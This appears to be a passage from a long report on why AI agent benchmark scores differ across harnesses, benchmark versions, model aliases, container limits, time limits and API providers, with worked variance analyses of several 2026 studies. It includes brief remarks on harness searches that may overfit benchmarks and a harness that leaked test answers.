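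A more consequential change came on February 12, 2026, when Epoch AI upgraded the agent harness, environments and token limits it uses for SWE-bench Verified. It called the new set-up version 2.0.0 but kept the benchmark's name. When it ran key models again, their scores rose significantly. Some of the apparent progress between an Epoch AI score from January and one from March would therefore come from the change in the test. Epoch AI's default graph now leaves out results from before version 2.0.0, but articles that quote the older numbers can still mislead readers. Because all three parts of the set-up changed together, readers can't tell from the new scores which of them made the difference. Epoch AI released three more versions within a month and expected none of them to affect existing scores.

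Readers who drop the version number from a Terminal-Bench result can be badly misled. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, according to Terminal-Bench. Smaller revisions are harder to notice. For version 2.1, for example, the maintainers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. In one of them, the tests required the agent to leave a database file unchanged to the last byte, but the instructions did not mention this.

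Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, ran 19 agents on versions 2.0 and 2.1. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored about 12 points higher on 2.1, while the two weakest agents lost some accuracy. Five tasks produced almost 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Agents had often solved these five correctly, but the old tests had rejected their work. The order of the agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions (1 would mean an identical order) and no agent moving more than three places. So a large lead on 2.0 probably still holds on 2.1, but a new model that scores ten points higher on 2.1 than the old one did on 2.0 may be no better.

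Scores can also differ when the test is exactly the same. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks with three models and two agent harnesses. The pass@1 score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. A gap of two or three points between single runs may therefore be due to chance, with no hidden difference between the tests.

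### Harness names

Many evaluators report using "ReAct", short for "reason and act". The name comes from a paper that researchers at Princeton and Google published in October 2022. In the original pattern, as Cable (2026) describes it, the model writes a thought and then an action, such as a web search, reads the result, and starts again.

METR, a non-profit research group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, uses the name ReAct for a very simple loop in which an agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Its description doesn't include a written thought before each action. By this standard, mini-SWE-agent would be a ReAct harness too.

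In Inspect, `react()` is a larger program with its own rules for ending a run. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* explains that the loop continues until the model calls a tool named `submit()`. If the model stops calling tools before then, the harness sends a message telling it to continue or submit. Some other ReAct loops end at that point. Suppose an agent has edited the Django username pattern in one of the two necessary places and then writes "Next I will fix the second one" without calling a tool. Inspect would prompt it to continue, and it might well finish the repair, whereas a loop that ends there would submit the repair half done.

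`react()` also has options that change what a score means. The agent gets one attempt by default, but an evaluator can allow three. The harness then runs the task's grader after each submission and lets the agent try again if the answer was wrong. Succeeding on the third try with this feedback is different from succeeding on the first. Other options shorten the history when it grows too long or repeat a request that the model has refused. The description "Inspect's ReAct agent" fits any of these configurations.

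The same name can even refer to different harnesses in different versions of one software library. DSPy, a framework for writing programs that call language models, has an agent loop called `dspy.ReAct`. Through version 3.4, it runs one tool per turn and then makes a separate model call to extract the final answer. According to DSPy's *ReAct and ReActV2*, version 3.5 will use a different implementation under the same name. The new loop allows several tool calls per turn, and the model submits its final answer directly. When the history no longer fits in the context window, the old loop drops the oldest steps and retries up to three times, while the new one keeps them and makes one last request for an answer. An evaluator who upgrades DSPy could therefore change how the harness behaves without editing the line of code that names it.

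*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three agent harnesses across five models. Its preregistered plan described one of them as "triframe-style multi-agent", but that harness works differently from Triframe, which is a METR harness. In Triframe, before every action, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The harness then executes only the highest-rated action. In Starace's harness, a planner divides the task into parts, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater reviews the progress and either accepts it or asks for changes.

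The most important difference is that Triframe's raters judge an action before the agent takes it, while Starace's rater reviews the work afterwards. If an agent is about to delete a file that it will need, Triframe's raters can choose another action while the file still exists. Starace recognised that the two designs were substantively different and renamed the one in the paper Planner-Actor-Rater, but the name "Triframe" still appears in the paper's results, including in a heading that contrasts it with ReAct. A reader who skips the methods could easily take the result for a finding about METR's harness.

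The ReAct baseline in the same experiment had different tools from the other two harnesses. It was the standard GAIA agent from Inspect's collection of benchmarks, with a command line, Python and a web browser. The other two had a command line, Python, a text editor and a search tool. Starace had planned to give all three the same tools, and acknowledges that every comparison with ReAct therefore reflects differences in both the loop and the tools. This affects the study's most striking result, a 28-point gap between ReAct and Planner-Actor-Rater for one model. It doesn't affect the comparison between Planner-Actor-Rater and the third harness, which writes a plan and then executes it, because those two had the same tools. However, Claude and Gemini may have searched the web with different engines, because Inspect's search tool uses the model provider's own search service where there is one.

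Evaluators modify products too, so a product name can be inexact in the way "ReAct" is, even though a company controls what goes into the product. When METR tested GPT-5 in Codex and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, it added messages that told the agent how many tokens it had left, along with retries for requests that timed out. For one family of tasks, it ran a version without the token messages because of a problem with scoring. These changes are sensible for a test without a human user, but they mean that METR did not test exactly the program that a developer installs. "Codex" is also part of a model's name, so a "Codex score" could refer to either the harness or the model. METR ran the Codex harness with ordinary GPT-5, and thought it plausible that another model, GPT-5-Codex, would be much better at using that harness.

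Harnesses with different names can also be nearly alike. METR used to run many of its tests in a harness called Modular, which it describes as very similar to ReAct. Someone who saw "Modular" in an old result and "ReAct" in a new one might attribute a difference in scores to the harness, when the harness probably didn't cause it.

Products also change quickly. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the releases of five open-source coding harnesses between March 2025 and February 2026. Codex had 518 in 293 days, or 12.4 a week. OpenCode averaged 18.0 a week, Google's Gemini CLI 10.3, Alibaba's Qwen Code 10.0 and OpenHands CLI 1.5. Microsoft's code editor VS Code, a conventional project included for comparison, averaged 0.8. At Codex's rate, a harness that kept updating itself during a two-week evaluation would go through about 25 releases.

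These figures probably overstate how often an ordinary user's version changes. Ben Sghaier and colleagues mention 43 stable versions of Qwen Code (eight early ones and the 35 they tested), but the full count is 288 releases, so most of those must be previews and nightly builds. That leaves about 1.5 stable releases a week, so two studies a month apart could still have used different software. The version can matter even when it has no clear effect on the success rate. With one fixed model, later releases of Qwen Code used nearly twice as many tokens as early ones, so a token budget that was ample for an early release could cut off a run on a later one.

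A fixed release number would identify which program ran, but not what kind of program it is. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. It contrasts a simple loop that retries until the tests pass with a search through a tree of possible patches, and a report could call either one a "coding agent".

### Model names

Some model names are aliases, which the provider can redirect to a newer version of the model. Two teams that call the same name, one in March and one in June, could therefore test different models, and nothing in their code would show it. Starace avoided this by using dated identifiers for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose undated names are aliases. For Claude models from version 4.6 on, the undated name is itself a fixed version, so a missing date leaves the version uncertain for Haiku 4.5 but not for Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview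 had no identifier more exact than the preview name, which Starace lists as a risk to reproducing the results.

The same model version can run in different modes. Starace planned to enable reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, for every model that supported it. Pilot runs showed that the cost would be hard to predict, so Starace left it off for all five. That is fair to the harnesses in the comparison, but Starace's score for "Claude Opus 4.7" measures the model without one of its main abilities. The score is therefore not comparable with one from a run with reasoning on, even if the tasks and tools are identical.

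Models with downloadable weights avoid the alias problem because anyone can keep a copy of the file, but several files may share one name. Poolside, which develops coding models, published the weights of Laguna XS.2. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes versions compressed into three number formats, FP8, INT4 and NVFP4, so that the model can run on hardware with less memory. This compression stores the model's numbers less precisely, which can reduce accuracy. Unless an evaluator reports the format, "Laguna XS.2" could mean the original or any of the compressed versions.

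### Container resources and time limits

The names of the model, harness and benchmark don't specify every setting used in a test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes how the company found one such setting. The company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model.

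The benchmark specifies an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount and shut the container down the moment it used more. The official leaderboard ran on a service that let containers exceed the amount briefly. Both followed the same specification, but a one-second jump in memory use above the specified amount would stop an agent only on Anthropic's system.

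Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits, with the same Claude model, agent harness and tasks. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without limits than under strict enforcement. If resources had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

Anthropic attributes the rise primarily to fewer container errors, but the drop in errors cannot explain all of it. When Anthropic raised the limit to three times the specification, container errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but success rates stayed within noise because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors by only another 1.6 points, yet success rose by almost 4. Even if every crash prevented in that last step had become a success, more than 2 points of the gain would have come from something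 else. Agents could now do things the limits had prevented, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory, and this produced the rest of the gain.

One task requires an agent to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a standard set of data-science packages, which uses up the memory under a tight limit before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves using only what Python already includes, and succeed under tight or loose limits. A tight limit therefore favours models that use little memory, while a loose one helps models that rely on heavy tools. Anthropic considers both approaches worth testing, but thinks a single score should not cover both without explanation.

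It is less clear whether the result holds for other models and benchmarks. The effect went in the same direction for other Claude models but varied in size, and Anthropic did not test other companies' models rigorously. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Epoch AI says in its post on benchmarking that the environment typically has little impact unless it is broken or lets agents cheat. That fits the SWE-bench result better than the result for Terminal-Bench, whose tasks need more resources. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard leads of less than 3 points until the set-ups are known to match, which seems reasonable for Terminal-Bench and perhaps strict for SWE-bench.

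Time limits can have a much larger effect. More than half of the failed trials that Buchanan and colleagues examined on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Gemini CLI. At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, a harness from the Terminal-Bench team. Most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long. The original scores were correct, but they mainly showed that GPT-5.4 was faster in Codex. A leaderboard row that didn't state the time limit would suggest that it could solve more tasks there.

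### API providers and interfaces

Most evaluators use an API to send requests to a provider, a company that runs the model for them. Many providers offer the same open model under the same name. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, with four runs for each combination and everything else held constant. Every model's score depended on the provider, though some varied more than others.

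Many of the differences came from faults in the service. Some providers rejected requests when too many arrived, and some returned empty or incomplete answers. Others cut answers off below the length they advertised, which is a serious problem for a reasoning model. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to run GPQA Diamond properly, and Epoch AI had to drop some providers because they didn't allow enough. In one case, requests for gpt-oss went through the intermediary OpenRouter to Amazon Bedrock, and the reasoning setting did not arrive correctly. All three levels of effort then performed the same, so an evaluator could have unknowingly mislabeled a score as "high" effort.

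Newer models were affected more, with providers serving GLM-4.6, then a recent release, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Epoch AI points out that bugs are often present when a model is new and disappear over time, so the earliest independent scores, which tend to attract the most attention, may be the least reliable.

The interface used to call a model also affects its score. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified when developers use its newer Responses API instead of Chat Completions, an older format that many other companies have copied. Epoch AI cites a 23-point difference, reported by the Chinese developer MiniMax, between MiniMax's own interface and Chat Completions on tau-bench, where an agent has to help a customer played by a second model.

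MiniMax's model M2 alternates between thinking and using tools. MiniMax (2025) reports that M2 scored 87 on Tau², the successor to tau-bench, when each request included the model's thinking from earlier turns, and 64 when requests left it out. Including the thinking also added 12.6 points on BrowseComp (a test of web research), 7.8 on GAIA and 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified.

According to MiniMax, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Chat Completions has no way to send the model's earlier reasoning back to it. Anthropic's interface does, but many applications leave the reasoning out there too. The 23 points therefore measure the effect of losing that reasoning. The loss is unavoidable with Chat Completions, but an agent harness can also cause it with Anthropic's interface by omitting the reasoning, so naming the interface would help a reader only if the interface was the cause. In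 Zhang and colleagues' formula, the lost reasoning is part of the accumulated state *s*ₜ but is missing from the text *c*(*s*ₜ) that the model receives.

Epoch AI ranks the scaffold as the largest influence on scores among the choices in setting up a benchmark, but over the whole process it ranks the model provider first, especially for open models. The provider's rank depends partly on Epoch AI's decision to count persistent request errors as wrong answers in its provider test. When an evaluator reaches a closed model through the developer's own service and retries failed requests until they succeed, the agent harness is likely to matter more than the provider.

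### What better names could fix

Evaluators could remove several of these ambiguities by using longer names. "SWE-bench Verified, 484 tasks, Epoch AI version 2.0.3" would distinguish Epoch AI's current test from its earlier one and from OpenAI's run of 477 tasks. A release number would specify which version of Codex was used, and a dated identifier would specify which version of a model was tested when its ordinary name is an alias. These details would fit in a leaderboard row or just below it.

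With version 4.0, Terminal-Bench adopted a rule that links version numbers to whether old results can still be used. If the first number changes, the tasks, prompts or resources are different, and evaluators have to run the agents again. If the second changes, only the grading is different, and they can regrade the old attempts. If only the third changes, the old scores remain valid. Version 4.0 raised the first number because, among other changes, it removed eight tasks and gave every task a time limit of eight hours. Version 2.1 changed instructions and resources, so under this rule it should have been 3.0. Readers therefore can't use version numbers from before the rule to determine which results are comparable.

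A benchmark's version number tracks only the changes its maintainers make. Terminal-Bench's maintainers repaired 28 tasks for version 2.1, and in 12 of them something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed after release. Two runs of "Terminal-Bench 2.0" a few months apart could therefore have had different tasks, even though both were correctly named. A version number also would not have distinguished Anthropic's strict containers from the lenient ones used for the official leaderboard, because both used version 2.0's resource specification.

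To spot differences like these, a reader needs a full record of the run: the prompts and tools, the limits and how the system enforced them, the provider, the dates, and how failed requests were handled. The record also has to show what happened as well as what the evaluator intended. On the affected route to Amazon Bedrock, a configuration file would have listed the correct reasoning effort for gpt-oss, and only the model's behaviour revealed the error.

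## How much can changing the harness change the score?

Published scores for the same model in different harnesses differ by anywhere from a fraction of a point to nearly 50 points. Most of the largest gaps come from public leaderboards, where other things besides the harness usually differ too. In controlled experiments, gaps of 5 to 15 points are more typical, though a few are much larger.

### Gaps on public leaderboards

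Epoch AI reports that switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points. For Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot AI, the difference was up to 15 points, or 75 of the benchmark's 500 bugs. Epoch AI also says that harnesses matter most for weaker models, but later experiments have produced conflicting results on this.

Guo and colleagues examined the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, where different teams submit results for the same model in different harnesses. The leaderboard had results from at least three harnesses for 20 models. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 13.6 points, and 14 of the 20 had a gap of 10 points or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's own Gemini CLI and 80.2% in a harness called TongAgents. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in Meta-Harness.

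Newer models raised scores on the same leaderboard by even more. In Codex, GPT-5 scored 49.6%, GPT-5.2 scored 62.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 82.2%. Codex itself probably changed over that period too, so the newer models may not account for the full 32.6-point gain.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), based at Princeton University, compares harnesses more systematically. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) describe 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. On two of the benchmarks, they ran the models both in a harness designed for that benchmark and in a general-purpose one. Some models ran at two levels of reasoning, which made 12 comparisons per benchmark. The specialized harness scored higher in 11 of the 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of the 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents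 reproduce the results of published research.

If the two harnesses were equally good and the comparisons were independent, 11 or more wins out of 12 would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time, and nine or more about 7% of the time. The comparisons share tasks and some models, so the real probabilities are somewhat higher. The general-purpose harness cost less than the specialized one in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so it could still be the better choice for some users.

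Zhang and colleagues cite HAL for some of these gaps on SWE-bench Verified Mini: 68% against 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46% against 12% for GPT-5, and a gap of nearly 48 points for o4-mini. Sonnet 4.5 is not among the nine models in the HAL paper, so its scores probably come from the project's website. A 34-point gap on this benchmark is only 17 tasks. The usual formula gives the Sonnet gap a standard error of about 9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it, but the true difference could be from about 16 to 52 points. Kapoor and colleagues ran most of their evaluations only once because of the cost.

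HAL also shows that which harness works better can depend on the model. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness, while OpenAI's models did better in the SeeAct harness.

On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SEAL, a standard harness for comparing models, and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to Zhang and colleagues. Both numbers are second-hand, from a leaderboard page by Morph, a vendor of tools for coding agents. On that page, the top six models score between 41.0% and 45.9% in SEAL. Zhang and colleagues point out that changing Opus's harness made about twice as much difference as changing the model (9.5 points against 4.9). But the top six models in any ranking tend to have similar scores, because every model that did worse is left out.

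### Why leaderboard gaps don't show which part matters

Under Zhang and colleagues' classification, the move from SEAL to Claude Code changed how the harness executed actions, which tools it offered and how it managed context. The 9.5-point gain is the combined effect of these changes. One change might have added 12 points while another subtracted 3, or a single tool might account for nearly all of the gain.

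Part of the gap between two scores may not come from the harness. Guo and colleagues warn about this in their comparison of GPT-5 variants on SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-5.2 or a similar setting, mini-SWE-agent scored 72.8% and OpenAI's own set-up scored 80.0%. The original GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, scored 65.0%. About half of the 15-point gap between 65.0% and 80.0% came from a newer model and more reasoning, so attributing all of it to the harness would be a mistake.

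Teams also put different amounts of work into their harnesses. Meta-Harness, which produced the high score for Claude Opus 4.6, uses an automated search to improve its own code. A similar method raised GPT-5.4 from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2. Such a search can find improvements that would help with any task, but also tricks that help only on the benchmark. Epoch AI warns that tailoring a harness to each model carries the same risk.

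The official harness for tau-bench's airline tasks contained some of the answers, because it gave models worked examples taken from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and had to discard the results. On an ordinary leaderboard, readers could have mistaken the inflated score for evidence of good harness design.

To find out which part of a harness matters, researchers have to change one part at a time. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) built a small harness with three parts that they could switch off separately, and used it to test two open models on medical tasks. One part summarized old messages, one helped the model keep a plan, and one showed the model all its tools so that it didn't have to search for them.

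The browser tasks required the agent to handle cases such as a refused insurance claim on simulated hospital and insurance websites. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B succeeded in 44% of runs with the full harness. Without summaries, it succeeded in only 5%, because the history exceeded the input limit in 67 of 72 runs. Removing the summaries made almost no difference on clinical calculations, which need much less text. Removing the planning tool reduced GPT-OSS-120B's score on the browser tasks from 18% to about zero but left Qwen's unchanged.

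The effect of summaries also depended on the input limit, which Wang and colleagues had set low so that the smaller harness would need them. The five finished products they tested with higher limits summarized in only 2% to 5% of runs. Summaries therefore cannot explain much of the difference between those products, even though removing them from the smaller harness sharply lowered its score.

### Three harnesses on GAIA

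Starace set the hypotheses for the GAIA experiment before collecting any data. Five models each attempted 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, three times in each of three harnesses. Of the 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 finished. The first hypothesis was that at least one model's Level 1 score would differ by 10 or more points between its best and worst harnesses. Claude Haiku 4.5's results confirmed it.

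The largest gap was at Level 2, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater. This 28-point gap excludes attempts that ended because Anthropic's service answered a web request with an error code that Anthropic's own software library could not read. This error mostly affected the two planning harnesses. If those attempts count as failures, the gap is 14 points.

Neither treatment is clearly right, because nobody knows how the lost attempts would have ended. Opus finished 82% of its Level 2 attempts in Planner-Actor-Rater. If the other 18% would all have failed, the gap is 14 points, and if they would all have succeeded, it is about 32. Even 14 points is a large gap, but the headline result depends heavily on what is assumed about the missing attempts.

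The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst harness in percentage points.

| Model | Level 1, faults excluded | Level 2, faults excluded | Level 2, faults counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Starace had predicted smaller gaps for stronger models, reasoning that a capable model depends less on its harness. The Claude models fit that prediction at Level 1, where the gap shrinks from 25 points for Haiku, the smallest model, to 3 for Opus, the largest. But at Level 2, Opus has the largest gap of all. A regression on all the results found that harness effects differed between models but not in the predicted direction, and Starace rejected the hypothesis.

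The table supports the prediction more than that verdict suggests. With faults excluded, the gaps for the models the plan named as strong (Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5) average 4 points at Level 1 and 17 at Level 2, compared with 19 and 24 for Haiku and Sonnet. The clear exception is Opus on the harder questions. This exception refutes a general rule that harnesses stop mattering as models improve, but it doesn't establish the opposite rule.

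The smallest gaps, GPT-5.5's 4 and 6 points, may also be mostly noise. Each gap is the best of three scores minus the worst, which can never be negative, so three equally good harnesses would still produce a positive gap by chance.

ReAct was also the only harness with a web browser instead of a search tool. At Level 2, agents made an average of 22.0 tool calls per attempt in ReAct, 8.8 in Planner-Actor-Rater and 6.4 in planner-then-executor. Some of that difference could come from clicking through web pages.

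Only the two planning harnesses had the same tools, so comparing them best isolates the effect of how a harness organizes the work. In Starace's regression, Planner-Actor-Rater multiplied Opus's odds of a correct answer by 3.3 compared with ReAct, and planner-then-executor by 3.6. They helped Opus about equally, even though only Planner-Actor-Rater has a rater that reviews the work. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something they share, such as their tools or the initial plan.

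How the work was organized seems to have mattered more for other models. Gemini did best in planner-then-executor, scoring 86.0% at Level 2 compared with 75.2% in Planner-Actor-Rater, although the confidence intervals overlap. Haiku did worst in planner-then-executor, scoring only 22.6% at Level 1, between 16 and 23 points lower than in Planner-Actor-Rater.

### Seven products and ten models

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven finished products (Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Hermes, Goose and Nanobot) on 300 tasks that imitate everyday computer work, such as cleaning sales data or updating a register of documents. In every harness, ten models attempted the 274 general tasks, and seven models attempted the 26 tasks that involve images or other non-text material. Each of the 20,454 combinations of task, model and harness ran once.

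The grader divides a task into three to seven parts and gives credit for each part the agent completes. An agent that leaks sensitive data or takes a forbidden action gets zero. The scores are therefore averages of partial credit, not pass rates.

For nine of the ten models, the gap between the best and worst harnesses on the general tasks was between 5.0 and 9.5 points. Nanobot was the lowest-scoring harness for six of the nine. Without it, the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, falls from 6.6 points to 3.3. Including one weak harness can therefore double the gap that a study reports.

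The tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points. Part of the gap arose because Qwen requested tools that did not exist in Goose. It did so 69 times in the 261 Goose runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, and 68 of those requests were for `read` or `read_file`. OpenCode has a tool for reading files, but in Goose a model has to read text files through the command line, as other models did. The failed requests occurred on only 33 tasks, so they cannot explain the whole gap. In some other Goose runs, Qwen made the right decisions but never wrote the required files.

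Some models had even larger gaps on the tasks with images. Kimi-K3, for example, scored 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw. These scores come from 26 tasks with one attempt at each, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable.

Average scores that include partial credit can hide differences in how often a model fully completes a task, which matter to a user who needs the whole job done. GLM-5.3's average score varied by 8.5 points across harnesses, but the share of tasks on which it earned full credit varied by 13.5 points, from 22.3% in Codex to 35.8% in OpenCode. Yao and colleagues also used some of the tasks to choose a harness for each model, then tested those choices on the rest. Compared with using one harness for every model, this raised the rate of full credit by about 2.5 points but changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points.

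Stronger models' scores generally varied less across harnesses. The correlation between a model's average score and this variation was −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen. This agrees with Epoch AI's view that weaker models depend more on the harness, though Opus 4.7's behaviour on the harder GAIA questions is an exception.

### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Zhang and colleagues argue that when leading models of comparable ability work on long tasks, changing the harness often affects scores at least as much as changing the model. They call this the "Binding Constraint Thesis."

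Part of their argument follows from the agent loop, in which the model sees only the text the harness sends it. It therefore depends on the harness whether important information stays in that text, whether anything detects an error, and how soon the model learns of it. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but on this view it cannot make up for a harness that doesn't show it the mistakes it does make.

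This is a good reason to expect harnesses to matter, but it doesn't show that they matter more than models. All ten models used the same harness, Goose. Some models that requested a missing tool recovered by using the command line, but Qwen often did not, so recovery depended on the model as well as the harness.

Zhang and colleagues measure the two effects by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Let *B*(*M*, *H*) be the score of model *M* in harness *H*. Harness variance, HV(*M*), is the variance of one model's scores across the harnesses. Model variance, MV(*H*), is the variance of the models' scores within one harness.

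They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, chosen to preserve the benchmark's mix of difficulty. Each combination ran twice, with at most 50 steps per task. The harnesses were successive versions of one design:

- *H*₁ kept the full history, gave the model long descriptions of every tool, and did not retry failed tools.
- *H*₂ summarized older steps, retrieved relevant ones, offered fewer tools, and retried after temporary failures.
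- *H*₃ added checks after each step, detection of repeated or contradictory actions, and a way to return to an earlier state.

The scores are percentages, and the variances are in squared percentage points.

| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *H*₁ | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| *H*₂ | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| *H*₃ | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| HV | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

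GLM-5.1's three scores, one per harness, average 58.2. They differ from that mean by -5.7, -1.7 and +7.3 points, which gives a variance of 29.56. The variance across harnesses, averaged over the three models, is 18.48. This is 7.8 times the variance across models, which averages 2.37 over the three harnesses.

That ratio doesn't separate the two effects completely. A score can also depend on how well a particular model suits a particular harness, which statisticians call an interaction. Wang and colleagues prove that the interaction is part of both averages. To separate it, write each score as

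*B*(*M*, *H*) = μ + α(*M*) + β(*H*) + γ(*M*, *H*),

where μ is the mean of all nine scores, α is how far a model's own average lies from μ, β is the same for a harness, and γ is whatever remains.

The mean of all nine scores is 58.1. The harness averages are 53.2, 58.0 and 63.2, and the model averages are 58.2, 59.0 and 57.2. The total variance in the scores is the sum of the variance of the harness averages, the variance of the model averages and the variance of the remainder.

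| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 16.67 | 88% |
| Model | 0.56 | 3% |
| Interaction | 1.81 | 9% |
| Total | 19.04 | 100% |

The harness effect plus the interaction equals the original 18.48, and the model effect plus the interaction equals the original 2.37. The harness therefore accounts for nearly all the variation in this grid, even more clearly than the ratio of 7.8 suggests.

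The choice of models explains much of this. Zhang and colleagues picked three models with almost equal coding scores on a public leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), but they deliberately left features out of *H*₁ that *H*₃ has. When researchers choose similar models and design different harnesses, they should expect the harness to account for most of the variation.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and say the ratio of 7.8 is not universal. They can also reply that leaderboards are mostly useful for choosing between models that are close. That is a fair defence of the narrow claim, but it doesn't support the broader idea that harnesses generally matter more than models.

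*H*₁ may also have been unusually weak. GPT-5.4 scored 55.0% in it and 63.5% in *H*₃, while the original GPT-5, an older model, scored 65.0% at medium effort on the full benchmark. The samples of tasks differ, so a gap of a point or two would not be meaningful, but GPT-5.4 in *H*₁ scored ten points below the older model. Zhang and colleagues' limits of 50 steps and 4,096 output tokens per call may have contributed. In their logs, agents in *H*₁ often reached a plausible repair and then ran out of steps or lost track of earlier work. A higher limit might have narrowed the gap between *H*₁ and *H*₃ somewhat, much as extra time removed most of the difference between two harnesses for GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench.

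Chance also affects these results, mainly the differences between models. If the 200 attempts behind each score were independent, each score would have a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200), or about 3.5 points. The difference between two scores would have a standard error of 4.9 points, so a gap would need to be nearly 10 points to be convincing. No two models in the same harness are more than 5 points apart. The average rise from *H*₁ to *H*₃ across three models is 10 points, about 3.5 times its standard error, so that effect is probably real.

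A standard error of 3.5 points may overstate the uncertainty in comparisons on these particular tasks, because all the models attempted the same 100 and the two runs of each combination never differed by more than one point. That agreement is surprisingly close, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that single runs on all 500 tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Even if it is typical of this set-up, it shows only that repeated runs on the same tasks give similar scores. The models could still rank differently on another 100 tasks.

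Zhang and colleagues count six ranking reversals as evidence that the best model depends on the harness. Three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses give nine comparisons, each of which could show a reversal. GPT-5.4 beats Kimi K2.6 by 3.0 points in *H*₁ and in *H*₃ but loses by 0.5 points (one success in 200 attempts) in *H*₂, which counts as two reversals. In each of the six reversals, at least one of the two leads is 2.5 points (five successes in 200) or less. Models this close would often swap places if the experiment were repeated on new tasks, even in the same harness.

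### How the answer changes with the choice of models

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao and colleagues published a score for every model in every harness, so readers can check how much the choice of models matters. The next table shows the same calculation for their general tasks, first with all ten models and then with smaller groups.

| Models included | Average harness variance | Average model variance | Ratio |
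|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 25.8 | 47.2 | 0.55 |
| All except Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 4.3 | 4.5 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Across all ten models, the choice of model affects the score more than the choice of harness. Without the two weakest models, the effects are about equal. For the three models in the last row, whose average scores are within a quarter of a point of each other, the harness matters more. The tasks, harnesses and grading are the same in all three rows. Since each combination ran only once, chance adds to every variance and pulls the ratios towards 1, but it cannot explain why the ratio rises from 0.55 to 2.5 as the models become more similar.

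*MedicalHarness* reports a similar result. Besides using their small experimental harness, Wang and colleagues ran five open models in five finished harness products on 107 medical tasks, three times each (8,025 runs). They did not select the models for equal ability. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. Across the four kinds, the ratio of harness variance to model variance ranged from 0.18 for clinical calculations to 0.64 for finding facts in long patient records. When Wang and colleagues kept only three of the five models, the ratio for patient records rose to 1.45.

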